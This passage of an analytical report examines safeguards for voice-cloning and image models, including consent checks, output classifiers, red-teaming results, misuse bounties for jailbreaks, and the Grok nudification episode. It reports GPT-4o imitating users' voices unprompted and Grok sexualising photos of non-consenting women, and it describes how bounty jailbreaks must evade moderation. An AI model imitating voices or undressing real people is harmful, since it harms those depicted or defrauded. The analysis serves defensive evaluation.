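The rate has probably fallen since. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that a transcription model OpenAI released that December produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper, and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o transcription models. OpenAI tested the models on background noise and speech broken up by silence. These figures are relative, so they don't measure how often the new model still invents text. Taking 90% off the 1% in *Careless Whisper*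 wouldn't give that rate either, because the two tests used different recordings.

The danger grows when people act on a transcript without playing the recording. One Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. A threat invented by a transcription model could mislead an analyst in the same way. The military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original audio is an extra step.

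Misuse bounties rarely cover invented text, because it is a reliability failure that can happen without an attacker. Another example would also teach the developer little, since it already knows that models invent text. The developer needs to know how often this happens, and for which speakers and recording conditions. Measuring that takes thousands of recordings with human-checked transcripts, which are much easier to commission than to collect through a bounty.

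## Releasing speech synthesis and voice cloning

A large part of deciding how to release a speech synthesiser is deciding who may supply a recording of a voice for it to copy. OpenAI has changed its rules on this over time, and they still vary between customers.

### Voice Engine and its access levels

In late 2022, OpenAI first developed Voice Engine, which copies a voice from 15 seconds of speech. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model was trained on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text. To speak in a new voice, it starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result closely matches how that speaker would read the text. It needs no extra training for each speaker, whether that person is a stranger or an actor under contract.

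OpenAI widened access to the model in stages:

| Date | Who had access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI | Clone voices in internal tests |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users | Hear answers in preset voices |
| November 2023 | Software developers | Have any text read in one of six preset voices |
| March 2024 | A small group of partners | Create custom voices |

OpenAI created each of the six voices for developers from a 15-second sample it recorded with a professional actor. Developers were therefore already using the model's voice cloning in November 2023, but only on recordings OpenAI had chosen.

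The partners could choose their own recordings if they agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent, to get the original speaker's explicit approval, and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model, but it had to trust them to obtain consent.

OpenAI also intended the preview as a warning. It wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and it had been showing policymakers the technology since the summer of 2023. Holding a model back can help other people prepare, but only if they use the time and no rival releases an equivalent first. In June 2024 OpenAI had still not committed to a wide release.

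### Custom voices today

OpenAI now offers custom voices through its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. It limits copies of recorded voices to eligible customers, who must contact its sales team, and allows each organisation at most 20. Customers can use these voices to read text aloud or hold live conversations. In September 2026 the company opened GPT-Live, its conversational voice model, to API customers, with support for custom voices and telephone calls, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

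OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) lists nine voices for ChatGPT and mentions safeguards that prevent GPT-Live from imitating a real person. The public therefore gets preset voices, while vetted businesses can use the same model to clone voices.

Any API customer can also have OpenAI generate a voice from a written description, without a recording or anyone's consent. The description can cover accent, apparent age, pitch, roughness and pace. Each organisation can create up to 100 of these voices, which work only with GPT-Live. OpenAI prohibits children's voices and requests to imitate a named person, a public figure or a fictional character.

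Describing a voice is a poor way to imitate a particular person. "A hoarse woman in her sixties with a Yorkshire accent" fits thousands of women, and a son would probably notice that the caller was not his mother. But many scams don't need a familiar voice. Someone pretending to call from a bank only has to sound like a bank employee, and one of OpenAI's examples describes a calm, reassuring voice for customer support. A consent check doesn't help against this kind of fraud, because the fraudster hasn't copied anyone's voice. The developer has to detect it from the words spoken or from how the customer uses the service.

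A generated voice could also sound like a real person by accident. OpenAI warns that the voices may not be unique and that other customers may generate similar ones. Its instructions don't describe a test for resemblance to real people.

### Checking consent

The simplest consent check is a box that customers tick to say they have the speaker's permission, which costs a fraudster nothing. OpenAI requires more from customers who want to copy a recorded voice:

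1. The speaker records a fixed sentence, declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI's making a synthetic version of it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from the script.
2. The customer uploads a separate sample of up to 60 seconds, which the model will copy.
3. OpenAI compares the speakers in the two recordings and rejects the sample if they don't match.
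4. If both recordings pass, OpenAI creates the voice and gives the customer an identifier for using it.

The fixed sentence prevents a customer from submitting an ordinary interview or voicemail as proof of consent, because such a recording is unlikely to contain those words. If the customer reads the sentence himself and then uploads somebody else's voice to clone, the comparison is meant to catch the mismatch.

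OpenAI's instructions give no error rates for the comparison, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the comparison wrongly accepts one mismatched pair in 1,000 and wrongly rejects one genuine pair in 50. If 5,000 honest speakers and 100 impostors each tried once, it would reject about 100 honest speakers and probably every impostor. If each impostor could make 100 independent attempts, about ten impostors would eventually succeed. Limits on repeated attempts therefore matter as well as accuracy. Vetting also helps, because OpenAI can ask an approved business why its samples keep failing.

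Passing the check shows only that two recordings sound like the same person. It doesn't show who that person is, whether they were present when the customer made the request, or whether they agreed freely. An employer could pressure a receptionist into reading the sentence, and the recording would sound no different from one made willingly.

The sentence also names OpenAI but not the customer, the purpose or how long the permission lasts. An actor who agreed to narrate a cookbook would say the same words as one who agreed to record political advertisements. A customer can reuse one consent recording to create more voices from the same speaker. The actor needs a separate contract to limit what the customer does with the voices.

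The procedure also excludes some people who have very good reason to clone their own voice. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may have hours of old recordings but can't read the sentence aloud. A service could make an exception on medical evidence, but its staff would then have to judge the evidence in each case.

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, makes cloning easier to obtain. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, customers can create up to 30 voices free of charge in the company's web console, from clips of up to two minutes, and use them immediately. Only customers with an enterprise contract can create voices through the API. This restriction makes it harder to clone voices in bulk, because API customers can automate the process while console users have to create each voice by hand.

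An API request to xAI requires only the clip, and the documentation lists no optional field for a consent recording. If xAI checks the speaker's consent, it would have to do so elsewhere, such as in the console or when the customer signs the contract. OpenAI requires the consent recording as part of its API process.

xAI offers the service only in the United States, and not in Illinois. It gives no reason, but the Illinois law on voiceprints is a likely one. The restriction may reduce xAI's legal exposure, but it gives little protection to people whose voices might be copied. It applies to where the service is available, so it does nothing for a woman in Chicago whose voice a customer in Texas uploads.

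### Catching an unapproved voice

A consent check can't prevent a model from imitating someone without being asked. During tests of GPT-4o, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model, unprompted, imitated the user's voice after hearing it in the conversation.

OpenAI responded by training the model on examples that kept to the chosen preset voice. It also added a classifier that compared the sound of each answer with the chosen voice while the model was speaking, and blocked the output if they didn't match.

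In August 2024 OpenAI reported the classifier's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real deviations it catches).

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

In English, 96 of every 100 alarms were correct, and the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal test. The second result depends on which deviations the test included. The test used other preset voices, various human voices, and clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt.

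A false alarm cuts off the conversation, so someone practising Portuguese could lose a lesson mid-sentence. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English, and said it was working on the problem.

The precision figure isn't enough to calculate how often the classifier wrongly flags normal speech, because OpenAI did not report the ratio of deviations to normal clips in the test. At a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0, the classifier raises about four false alarms for every 100 deviations it catches. If the English test contained 100 deviations, those false alarms would be about 4% of the normal clips if there were 100 of them, but about 0.04% if there were 10,000. Over a million normal conversations, the classifier would wrongly cut off about 40,000 at the first rate and about 400 at the second.

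The classifier worked with a short list of voices that OpenAI had already approved. On a service with custom voices, a similar classifier could detect whether the model's output matched the voice the customer supplied, but the service would still have to rely on the consent check to determine whether the customer had the right to use that voice.

### Red-teaming GPT-4o

The GPT-4o tests also involved more than 100 outside red-teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages. OpenAI gave them successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024:

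| Phase | Testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, with one request and one answer at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, including longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better safeguards, which could also produce images |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions in the iPhone app, in real-time conversation |

The testers looked for fraud and impersonation, among many other problems. Their findings led OpenAI to create several tests that it could rerun on later versions.

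For many of its safety tests, OpenAI used Voice Engine to turn existing written prompts into speech, then compared how GPT-4o handled the same requests in writing and aloud. The model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of the written tests and 93% of the spoken ones. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests in text therefore seems to carry over well to speech, at least when it is clear and synthetic. OpenAI noted that its test recordings might not reflect background noise, people talking over each other or different tones of voice.

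This finding supports using evidence from text to judge whether a voice model will explain how to commit a crime. It doesn't show whether the model will imitate a stranger's voice, because that risk has no equivalent in text. OpenAI had to test for it by judging the audio itself.

### Red-teaming GPT-Live

OpenAI repeated this kind of testing for GPT-Live in three rounds, starting with a version that had no safety training. It had testers cover impersonation, speaker identification and scams, as well as voices that sound like children's, sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance and audio distortions.

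The testers worked without system-level safeguards, so their results don't measure the finished product, which should be harder to misuse. The fourth phase of GPT-4o's testing came closer, because testers used the app as customers would.

In response to the first findings, OpenAI shifted its focus to sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, where the model needed improvement. It concluded that the model's behavior already complied with its policy on voice cloning and impersonation.

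OpenAI separately compared GPT-Live-1 with the model behind ChatGPT's previous voice mode. One test used recordings from real users who had agreed to share them, and the other used artificial prompts that targeted difficult cases. Higher scores mean safer answers:

| Topic | Real prompts: previous model | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Artificial prompts: previous model | Artificial prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
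|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that the previous model had handled poorly. Even so, GPT-Live-1 did slightly worse with real prompts on emotional reliance, an area OpenAI had prioritised, though OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant. The higher score on artificial prompts shows the risk of relying on them alone, since real users talk for longer and express themselves more ambiguously.

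None of the scores measures voice imitation, so outsiders have less evidence about this risk than they had for GPT-4o. The July tests also took place before GPT-Live was released with custom voices through the API in September. A low rate of voice cloning in ChatGPT would not show how well the consent check works for customers who are allowed to clone voices.

OpenAI has since replaced the model for some users. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-Live-1.1 has powered ChatGPT's voice feature for Plus and Pro subscribers since 15 October, and OpenAI opened it to developers on 20 November, Beijing time. The new version recognises spoken letters and digits more reliably, which would help a fraudster take a card number over the phone as much as it would help an airline take a booking reference.

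GPT-Live-1.1 also lets developers choose which model handles complicated tasks in the background. In July, OpenAI argued that work passed to its flagship models would inherit those models' safeguards. Whether that holds now depends on which model the developer chooses. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, and the July scores should not be taken as measurements of it.

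### The withdrawal of VibeVoice

All the controls described so far depend on the developer running the model. Microsoft published its VibeVoice speech model for download on 25 August 2025. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers, such as a podcast. On 5 September, Microsoft removed the code from its public project page because it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The company did not describe the misuse or say how many cases it had found.

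Copies stayed in circulation, and Microsoft's announcement mentioned only the code for running the model, not the weights. In 2026 the project page still listed a link to the speech model's weights, next to a demonstration marked "Disabled". Someone with the weights and an old copy of the code could still have run the model.

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft again released a model for download, the smaller VibeVoice-Realtime. It starts producing speech in about 300 milliseconds and can generate about ten minutes of it. It comes with preset voices, and on 16 December Microsoft added experimental voices in nine languages, along with 11 English styles.

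Releasing a speech model with preset voices is a compromise between withholding it and releasing one that can copy the voice in any recording. Preset voices make casual impersonation harder because users normally get only the voices Microsoft supplied. But people can alter a downloaded model, so the protection depends on how much work it takes to add new voices and whether an easier cloning tool exists elsewhere.

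Microsoft later released another speech model, which suggests that it objected to some abilities more than to downloadable speech synthesis in general. It still warns of impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and advises against using the models commercially without further testing, though fraudsters have no reason to follow that advice.

### What is known about voice fraud

Because the FBI and the FTC don't count voice-cloning fraud separately, nobody can tell from their statistics how much of it these measures prevent. A better reporting form would still leave many cases uncertain, because victims may not know whether they heard a cloned voice, a skilled mimic or a stranger on a bad line.

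Even a reliable count of cloned-voice scams wouldn't show whether OpenAI's check prevents them or only moves them to other companies' tools, because the count wouldn't include which models produced the voices.

Companies that host cloning services could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how many samples they reject because the speakers don't match, how many approved voices later lead to complaints of impersonation, and how quickly they disable those voices. Complaints about approved voices would be more informative than rejections, because each confirmed case would be a failure of the consent check or of the rules on how customers may use an approved voice. A high number of rejections would not by itself prove that a service had stopped much fraud, since honest customers also submit bad recordings.

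## Releasing image generators

A business that wants OpenAI to copy someone's voice must supply a recording of that person agreeing to it, but the company's image safeguards include no such step. Anyone with a ChatGPT account can upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for changes without the colleague's knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the company began rolling out the model to users on every ChatGPT tier on 8 September, the day of the announcement. Developers got two versions through the API, Flare as the default for most work and Sunburst for more precise editing.

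A rule requiring consent from everyone in a photograph would be hard to enforce, because holiday pictures include strangers and people restore portraits of relatives who have died. OpenAI therefore has to judge from the request and the picture whether an edit is acceptable. This problem became more pressing with the release of the image generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), because the generator could produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. OpenAI has used text and image classifiers to check requests since that launch.

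### One request through OpenAI's safeguards

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to Images 2.5 and types "put her in swimwear". If a language model classifies his words as violating OpenAI's policies, ChatGPT refuses the request before it reaches the image model.

If the words pass, a second model examines them along with the photograph. OpenAI trained this "safety reasoning model" to consider what the user seems to intend as well as what the picture shows. Images 2.5 also analyses the picture and the instruction together to catch malicious edits. OpenAI did not list this joint check among the safeguards for Images 2.0, released in April 2026.

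Checking the text and image together is useful because each can look innocent on its own. A clothes shop might type the same words about a picture of its own model, and a photograph of a colleague is harmless by itself. If the photograph shows a child, the combination is an obvious reason to refuse. But the check can't distinguish the colleague from the shop's model, because neither picture shows whether the woman agreed. OpenAI has to choose one rule for both, and a rule strict enough to protect the colleague will sometimes block the shop's legitimate requests.

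If the request gets through, the safety model then checks the finished picture and can still catch one that is more revealing than the request suggested.

After release, OpenAI also uses automated systems and human reviewers to search for patterns of misuse related to biological risks, and it suspends some of the accounts responsible. In November it added a different response for people who try to find child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT warns the user, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the warnings as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

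OpenAI's filter for abuse images, released the same month, addresses a problem that image generators have made worse. Companies can find known abuse images by matching them against a database, but a newly generated picture won't be in any database. Rodriguez and colleagues note that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified material. OpenAI's filter also estimates whether AI made the image, which could help investigators identify cases where a real child may need rescuing. Only vetted organisations can use it. That limit makes sense because an abuser with access could use the filter to check which images it misses.

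Early results show why people still need to review what the filter flags. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban, so banning every flagged user automatically would have led to about four times as many bans. Outsiders can contribute little to this kind of testing because producing such images is a crime, even for research.

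### How much each check catches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI ran the model on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader judged each resulting image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which of the forbidden images each check would have caught. The model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, in which it reasons and uses tools before generating an image.

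| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

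In instant mode, the prompt check alone would have missed 156 forbidden images and the image check alone 87. Together they missed only 27, so a second check is worth having even when it's weaker than the first. If their misses were independent, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same images, so they share some weaknesses, but not many.

A user who typed one of the test prompts had almost the same chance of seeing a forbidden image in thinking mode as in the other mode. The filters missed an eighth of thinking mode's forbidden images, a much larger share than in the other mode, but thinking mode produced far fewer of them before filtering because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. The forbidden images that remained were probably harder to recognise.

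### The September 2026 results

For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran its test prompts through both new versions and through Images 2.0 for comparison. The rows for sexual content cover only the prompts meant to produce sexual images.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts: harmless image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| All prompts: blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| All prompts: unsafe image shown | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
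| Sexual content: harmless image | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Sexual content: blocked | 89.1% | 84.5% | 87.6% |
| Sexual content: unsafe image shown | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |

Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference is not statistically significant, and neither is Flare's. OpenAI used a test that considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes, and checks whether those prompts favour one model more than chance would explain. Suppose there were 3,000 prompts, and Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 49 of them and Sunburst for 33, which would match the published percentages. If both models failed on nine of the same prompts, Images 2.0 alone failed on 40 and Sunburst alone on 24. Sixty-four tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

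The apparent fourfold improvement on sexual content is based on even less evidence. All the percentages for sexual content fit a test of 193 prompts, in which Sunburst would have shown one unsafe image, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. With one failure in 193, Sunburst's true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be almost 3%. Both new versions scored a perfect 0.00% for extremism, but this may also be weak evidence because the extremism percentages fit a test of only 39 prompts.

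OpenAI named more convincing deepfakes as the main new danger of Images 2.5, but it gave no separate rate for them. It counted compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category, along with religious satire and attempted jailbreaks. Sunburst showed unsafe images for 1.64% of the prompts in that category and Flare for 1.53%. Outsiders can't tell how many of those failures involved a real person.

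Figures from different system cards aren't comparable either. OpenAI reported in April that 0.9% of test prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards of Images 2.0 in instant mode, but the rate for Images 2.0 in the September test was 1.64%. Different prompts or different grading could account for the change, so it doesn't show that the model became less safe.

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, because nearly everyone who uses an image generator wants something harmless. Applying Sunburst's 1.09% to the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools would give 44 million unsafe images, a large overestimate. A better estimate needs the share of requests that are for forbidden images, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If one request in 10,000 were for a sexual image, there would be 400,000 attempts a week, and a miss rate of 0.52% would let through about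 2,100 images. If the share were one in 1,000, about 21,000 would get through. Both totals assume that people give up after one refusal, but a determined user can try again.

IBTimes UK (2026) reports that outside researchers at Mindgard, a security company, got ChatGPT to produce images that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

The number of unsafe images that reach users depends on how many images are generated as well as on the miss rate. OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week in September and 4 billion in November. If the share of bad requests and the miss rate stayed the same, about a third more unsafe images would have reached users each week.

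On 4 November OpenAI introduced Images 2.6, which works 50% faster and can make short animations. An output filter has to check an animation's movement as well as its individual frames, because movement can make a sequence sexual even if no single frame is. OpenAI lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, and the September results cover only the earlier models and their safeguards.

### Testing a picture for dangerous knowledge

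OpenAI also tests its image models for the dangers in its Preparedness Framework, although most of those tests were written for models that answer in text. For Images 2.5, it took existing questions on biology and cybersecurity, told the model to draw an image containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the final answer, using the same criteria as for text. It did not test for AI self-improvement, because an image model can't write and run code.

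Neither version reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. The method may understate a model's knowledge, since a correct answer could be marked wrong if the model draws it illegibly. OpenAI published the conclusion but not the scores.

The company nevertheless applied the biological safeguards it would use for a model that had reached High. It had started doing so with Images 2.0, after a different kind of test in April. OpenAI asked that model for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. An expert on biological weapons reviewed the pictures and judged that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough to potentially help.

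The April test better reflected the real danger, because someone planning an attack wants a usable diagram, and a model that does badly in an exam might still draw one. Images 2.5 draws more accurate infographics than its predecessor, so a low exam score would have been a poor reason to remove the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote a version of its biology policy for images, and the safety reasoning model applies it to everything users upload and everything the image model produces. OpenAI tested the Images 2.0 filter on 772 pictures in this risk category and found that it performed about as well as the company's text filters, but did not publish the rates.

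Evidence from text models applies to image models better in biology than in most areas, because a labelled diagram can convey the same instructions as a paragraph. If a language model can give instructions for something dangerous, an image model built on similar knowledge may be able to draw them. The safeguards still need separate tests, since a filter designed for chat messages can't check a diagram. Text models provide hardly any evidence about sexual deepfakes, because the harm depends on a recognisable face and body.

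### Provenance marks

Some generated images get past every check, and many acceptable ones can still mislead people. OpenAI therefore adds two provenance marks to the images its tools make. One is metadata in C2PA, an industry-standard format for recording where a file came from. The metadata is digitally signed, so software can detect whether anyone has changed it. The other is SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind that makes small changes to the picture itself, which people can't see but a detector can find.

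C2PA metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, such as which tool made the image, but screenshots don't preserve it and some websites remove it when users upload pictures. A watermark remains after a screenshot and many ordinary edits, but heavy changes can destroy it, and only someone with the right detector can check for it.

A mark is good evidence that an AI tool processed the image, but it doesn't show that the scene is invented. A genuine news photograph may get a mark when someone uses ChatGPT to brighten it. A politician caught in an embarrassing photograph could then point to the mark and call the whole picture a fake.

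A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Suppose that AI made 500 of the 1,000 pictures on a website, and that 200 of those 500 still have a detectable mark. Of the 800 unmarked pictures, 300 are AI-made, so an unmarked picture has a 37.5% chance of coming from an AI model. That chance would be even higher where most fakes come from downloaded models, because users of those models can leave the marks out.

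Developers can watermark audio in a similar way, and Google DeepMind has a version of SynthID for it. This may help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording and has time to check it. It doesn't help a mother who answers the phone and hears what sounds like her son, because she has neither a file nor a detector. Her phone company could check the call, but only if the fraudster had used a service that adds a watermark and the watermark survived the poor sound quality of a phone line.

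The EU now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that a grace period for systems on the EU market before 2 August ended on 2 December. Providers of those systems must now comply or risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Image models that anyone can download

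The Images 2.0 results give a rough idea of what would happen if OpenAI published the weights and people ran the model without its filters. In instant mode, users would have seen 685 forbidden images instead of 27, or about 25 times as many. Retraining the model could widen the gap.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion shows how hard it is to build a lasting limit into a downloadable image model. The first version came with a filter for sexual images, but users could remove it. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company removed sexual images from the training data. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and Stability AI loosened the data filter in the next version a few weeks later. Even with the stricter filter, users could train the model on sexual images themselves, because pictures of naked people are easy to find.

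*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt a released image model to produce images of a particular real person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Not every download led to a sexual image, and one person may have downloaded many add-ons. But the figures exclude add-ons that people made and never shared.

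A website that distributes such add-ons can at least make them harder for a casual user to find by removing them.

### Grok in early 2026

A hosted service can also cause harm on a large scale if its operator sets weak limits. xAI's chatbot Grok works inside the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often right under the original photograph.

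The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. The New York Times more cautiously estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

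These totals measure how much sexualised material Grok produced, not how much of it was abusive. The Center included people in swimwear or underwear, and did not examine the original pictures or the requests. Some users may have been editing pictures of themselves, or pictures that were already sexual.

On 9 January the company limited image generation through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, although people could still use Grok's separate app for free. This reduced the number of possible abusers and made the rest easier to trace, but the company was now charging for a feature people were using to humiliate women. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

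The second change addressed the actual problem, but it worked poorly at first. Reuters had nine reporters submit clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 later that month. With so few attempts, the difference between the two rounds could easily be due to chance.

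Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days of the first change. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission began formal proceedings against X on 26 January. A block protects people only in the country that imposes it, and it also stops people there from using the service harmlessly. An investigation can lead to lasting changes, but it does little for someone whose picture is already circulating.

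A misuse bounty would probably have added little in this case, because Grok's users were mostly making plain requests that it granted. Anyone who read the replies on X could see the failure. Paying people to find requests that still got through would have been useful only after xAI had decided that Grok should refuse such requests.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

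The ban applies to selling or supplying such a system and to using one. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in sexually explicit activities. Under the standard Jarovsky quotes, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and must apply to the particular image or recording, so a woman who agrees to pose for a photograph has not consented to someone using AI to undress her.

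The provision does not cover some of what happened on X. A picture that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so it may be lawful under this provision even though it humiliates her. Other laws, such as those on privacy or harassment, might still apply.

General-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. It is hard to define what counts as adequate, since every filter misses something. A regulator could require a low miss rate on a standard set of prompts, but a company could then tune its filters to that set. The regulator could instead ask how quickly the company fixes failures that others report, which would give companies more reason to invite outside testers. The European Commission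 is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The ban will be easiest to enforce against companies that run an app or website, because they have customers, payment accounts and a service they can change. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover prohibited systems, so giving an app away free does not exempt it from the ban.

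## The rules of a misuse bounty

OpenAI has changed the rules of its misuse bounties for biological risk several times. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) used ten questions on biological and chemical safety, while its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five, all on biology. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the later bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6.

| Part of the rules | What the organiser decides | OpenAI's choice for GPT-5.5 |
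|---|---|---|
| Target | Which model, and in which product | GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex |
| Forbidden result | What the safeguards should prevent | Answers to five biological safety questions |
| Proof of success | What a finder has to demonstrate | One prompt that gets all five answers from a clean chat without triggering moderation |
| Entry | Who may take part | Invited specialists and approved applicants |
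| Judging | How to decide whether a finding qualifies | No public grading criteria; partial awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| Secrecy | What a finder may publish | Nothing, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Legal protection | Which tests the company promises not to punish | No promise on the application page |
| Repair | What the company does with a finding | No commitment on the application page |

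### Target and entry

The GPT-5 rules named the model but no particular product. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI accepted only attacks in the desktop version of Codex, its coding tool. One model can have different filters in different products, so a narrow target makes it easier to tell which safeguards failed. But a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT, which far more people use, would have earned nothing.

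A bounty can also stop covering a model. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the programme continued with only GPT-5.6. OpenAI tells accepted researchers about later changes, so outsiders may not know which model it now pays people to attack.

OpenAI invites specialists it already trusts and judges other applicants by their affiliation and experience. Vetting makes sense for biology, because an open contest would encourage strangers to practise extracting dangerous instructions, and those who succeeded would keep the answers. But OpenAI may turn away a talented attacker who has no credentials. A voice-cloning bounty would need less vetting, since a clone of a consenting actor is harmless and plenty of tools can already make one.

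### How the success rule sets the difficulty

OpenAI reserved the full reward for a single prompt that gets every question answered. Suppose a prompt has a 50% chance of succeeding on each question, and the results are independent, like coin tosses. The chance that it clears them all is 0.5 multiplied by itself once for each question:

- five questions: 0.5⁵ = 3.1%
- ten questions: 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1%

Doubling the number of questions makes success 32 times less likely.

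Real results would not be independent. A prompt goes through the same model and filters on every question, so whatever gets it past them on one question will probably help on the next. Suppose instead that a tenth of prompts are very good and succeed on each question 95% of the time, while the rest succeed 45% of the time. The average is still 50%, but a prompt picked at random succeeds on all five questions 9.4% of the time and on all ten 6.0% of the time. The very good prompts usually pass either test, and the longer list mainly eliminates weaker prompts that got lucky.

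Questions also differ in difficulty. If the safeguards always block one question, no prompt can win. The cut from ten questions to five therefore doesn't show that the GPT-5.5 bounty was easier, especially since the model had also changed.

For GPT-5, OpenAI also offered a smaller award to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. This is far easier because a team can attack each question separately and keep the prompts that work. With a 50% chance of success per attempt and five independent attempts at each question, a team would get all ten answers 73% of the time. The GPT-5.5 rules did not include this award.

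Two other conditions make the task harder. The prompt must work from a clean chat, which rules out attacks that depend on a long earlier conversation. It also must not trigger moderation, so it has to get past the filters as well as the model's trained refusals.

Requiring one prompt to answer every question suits biology, where someone planning an attack would need reliable help with many steps. The rule is a poor fit for voices and images, because a fraudster may need only one voice, and a single picture can humiliate someone. Suppose a method produces a sexual image from four in ten photographs of clothed adults, and each result is independent. If a bounty required success on ten photographs in a row, the method would qualify about once in 9,500 tries. Yet someone with three photographs of the same woman would have a 78% chance of getting at least one sexual image of her. A bounty for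 image misuse should therefore pay according to how often a method works on photographs chosen by the organisers.

### Judging, secrecy and repair

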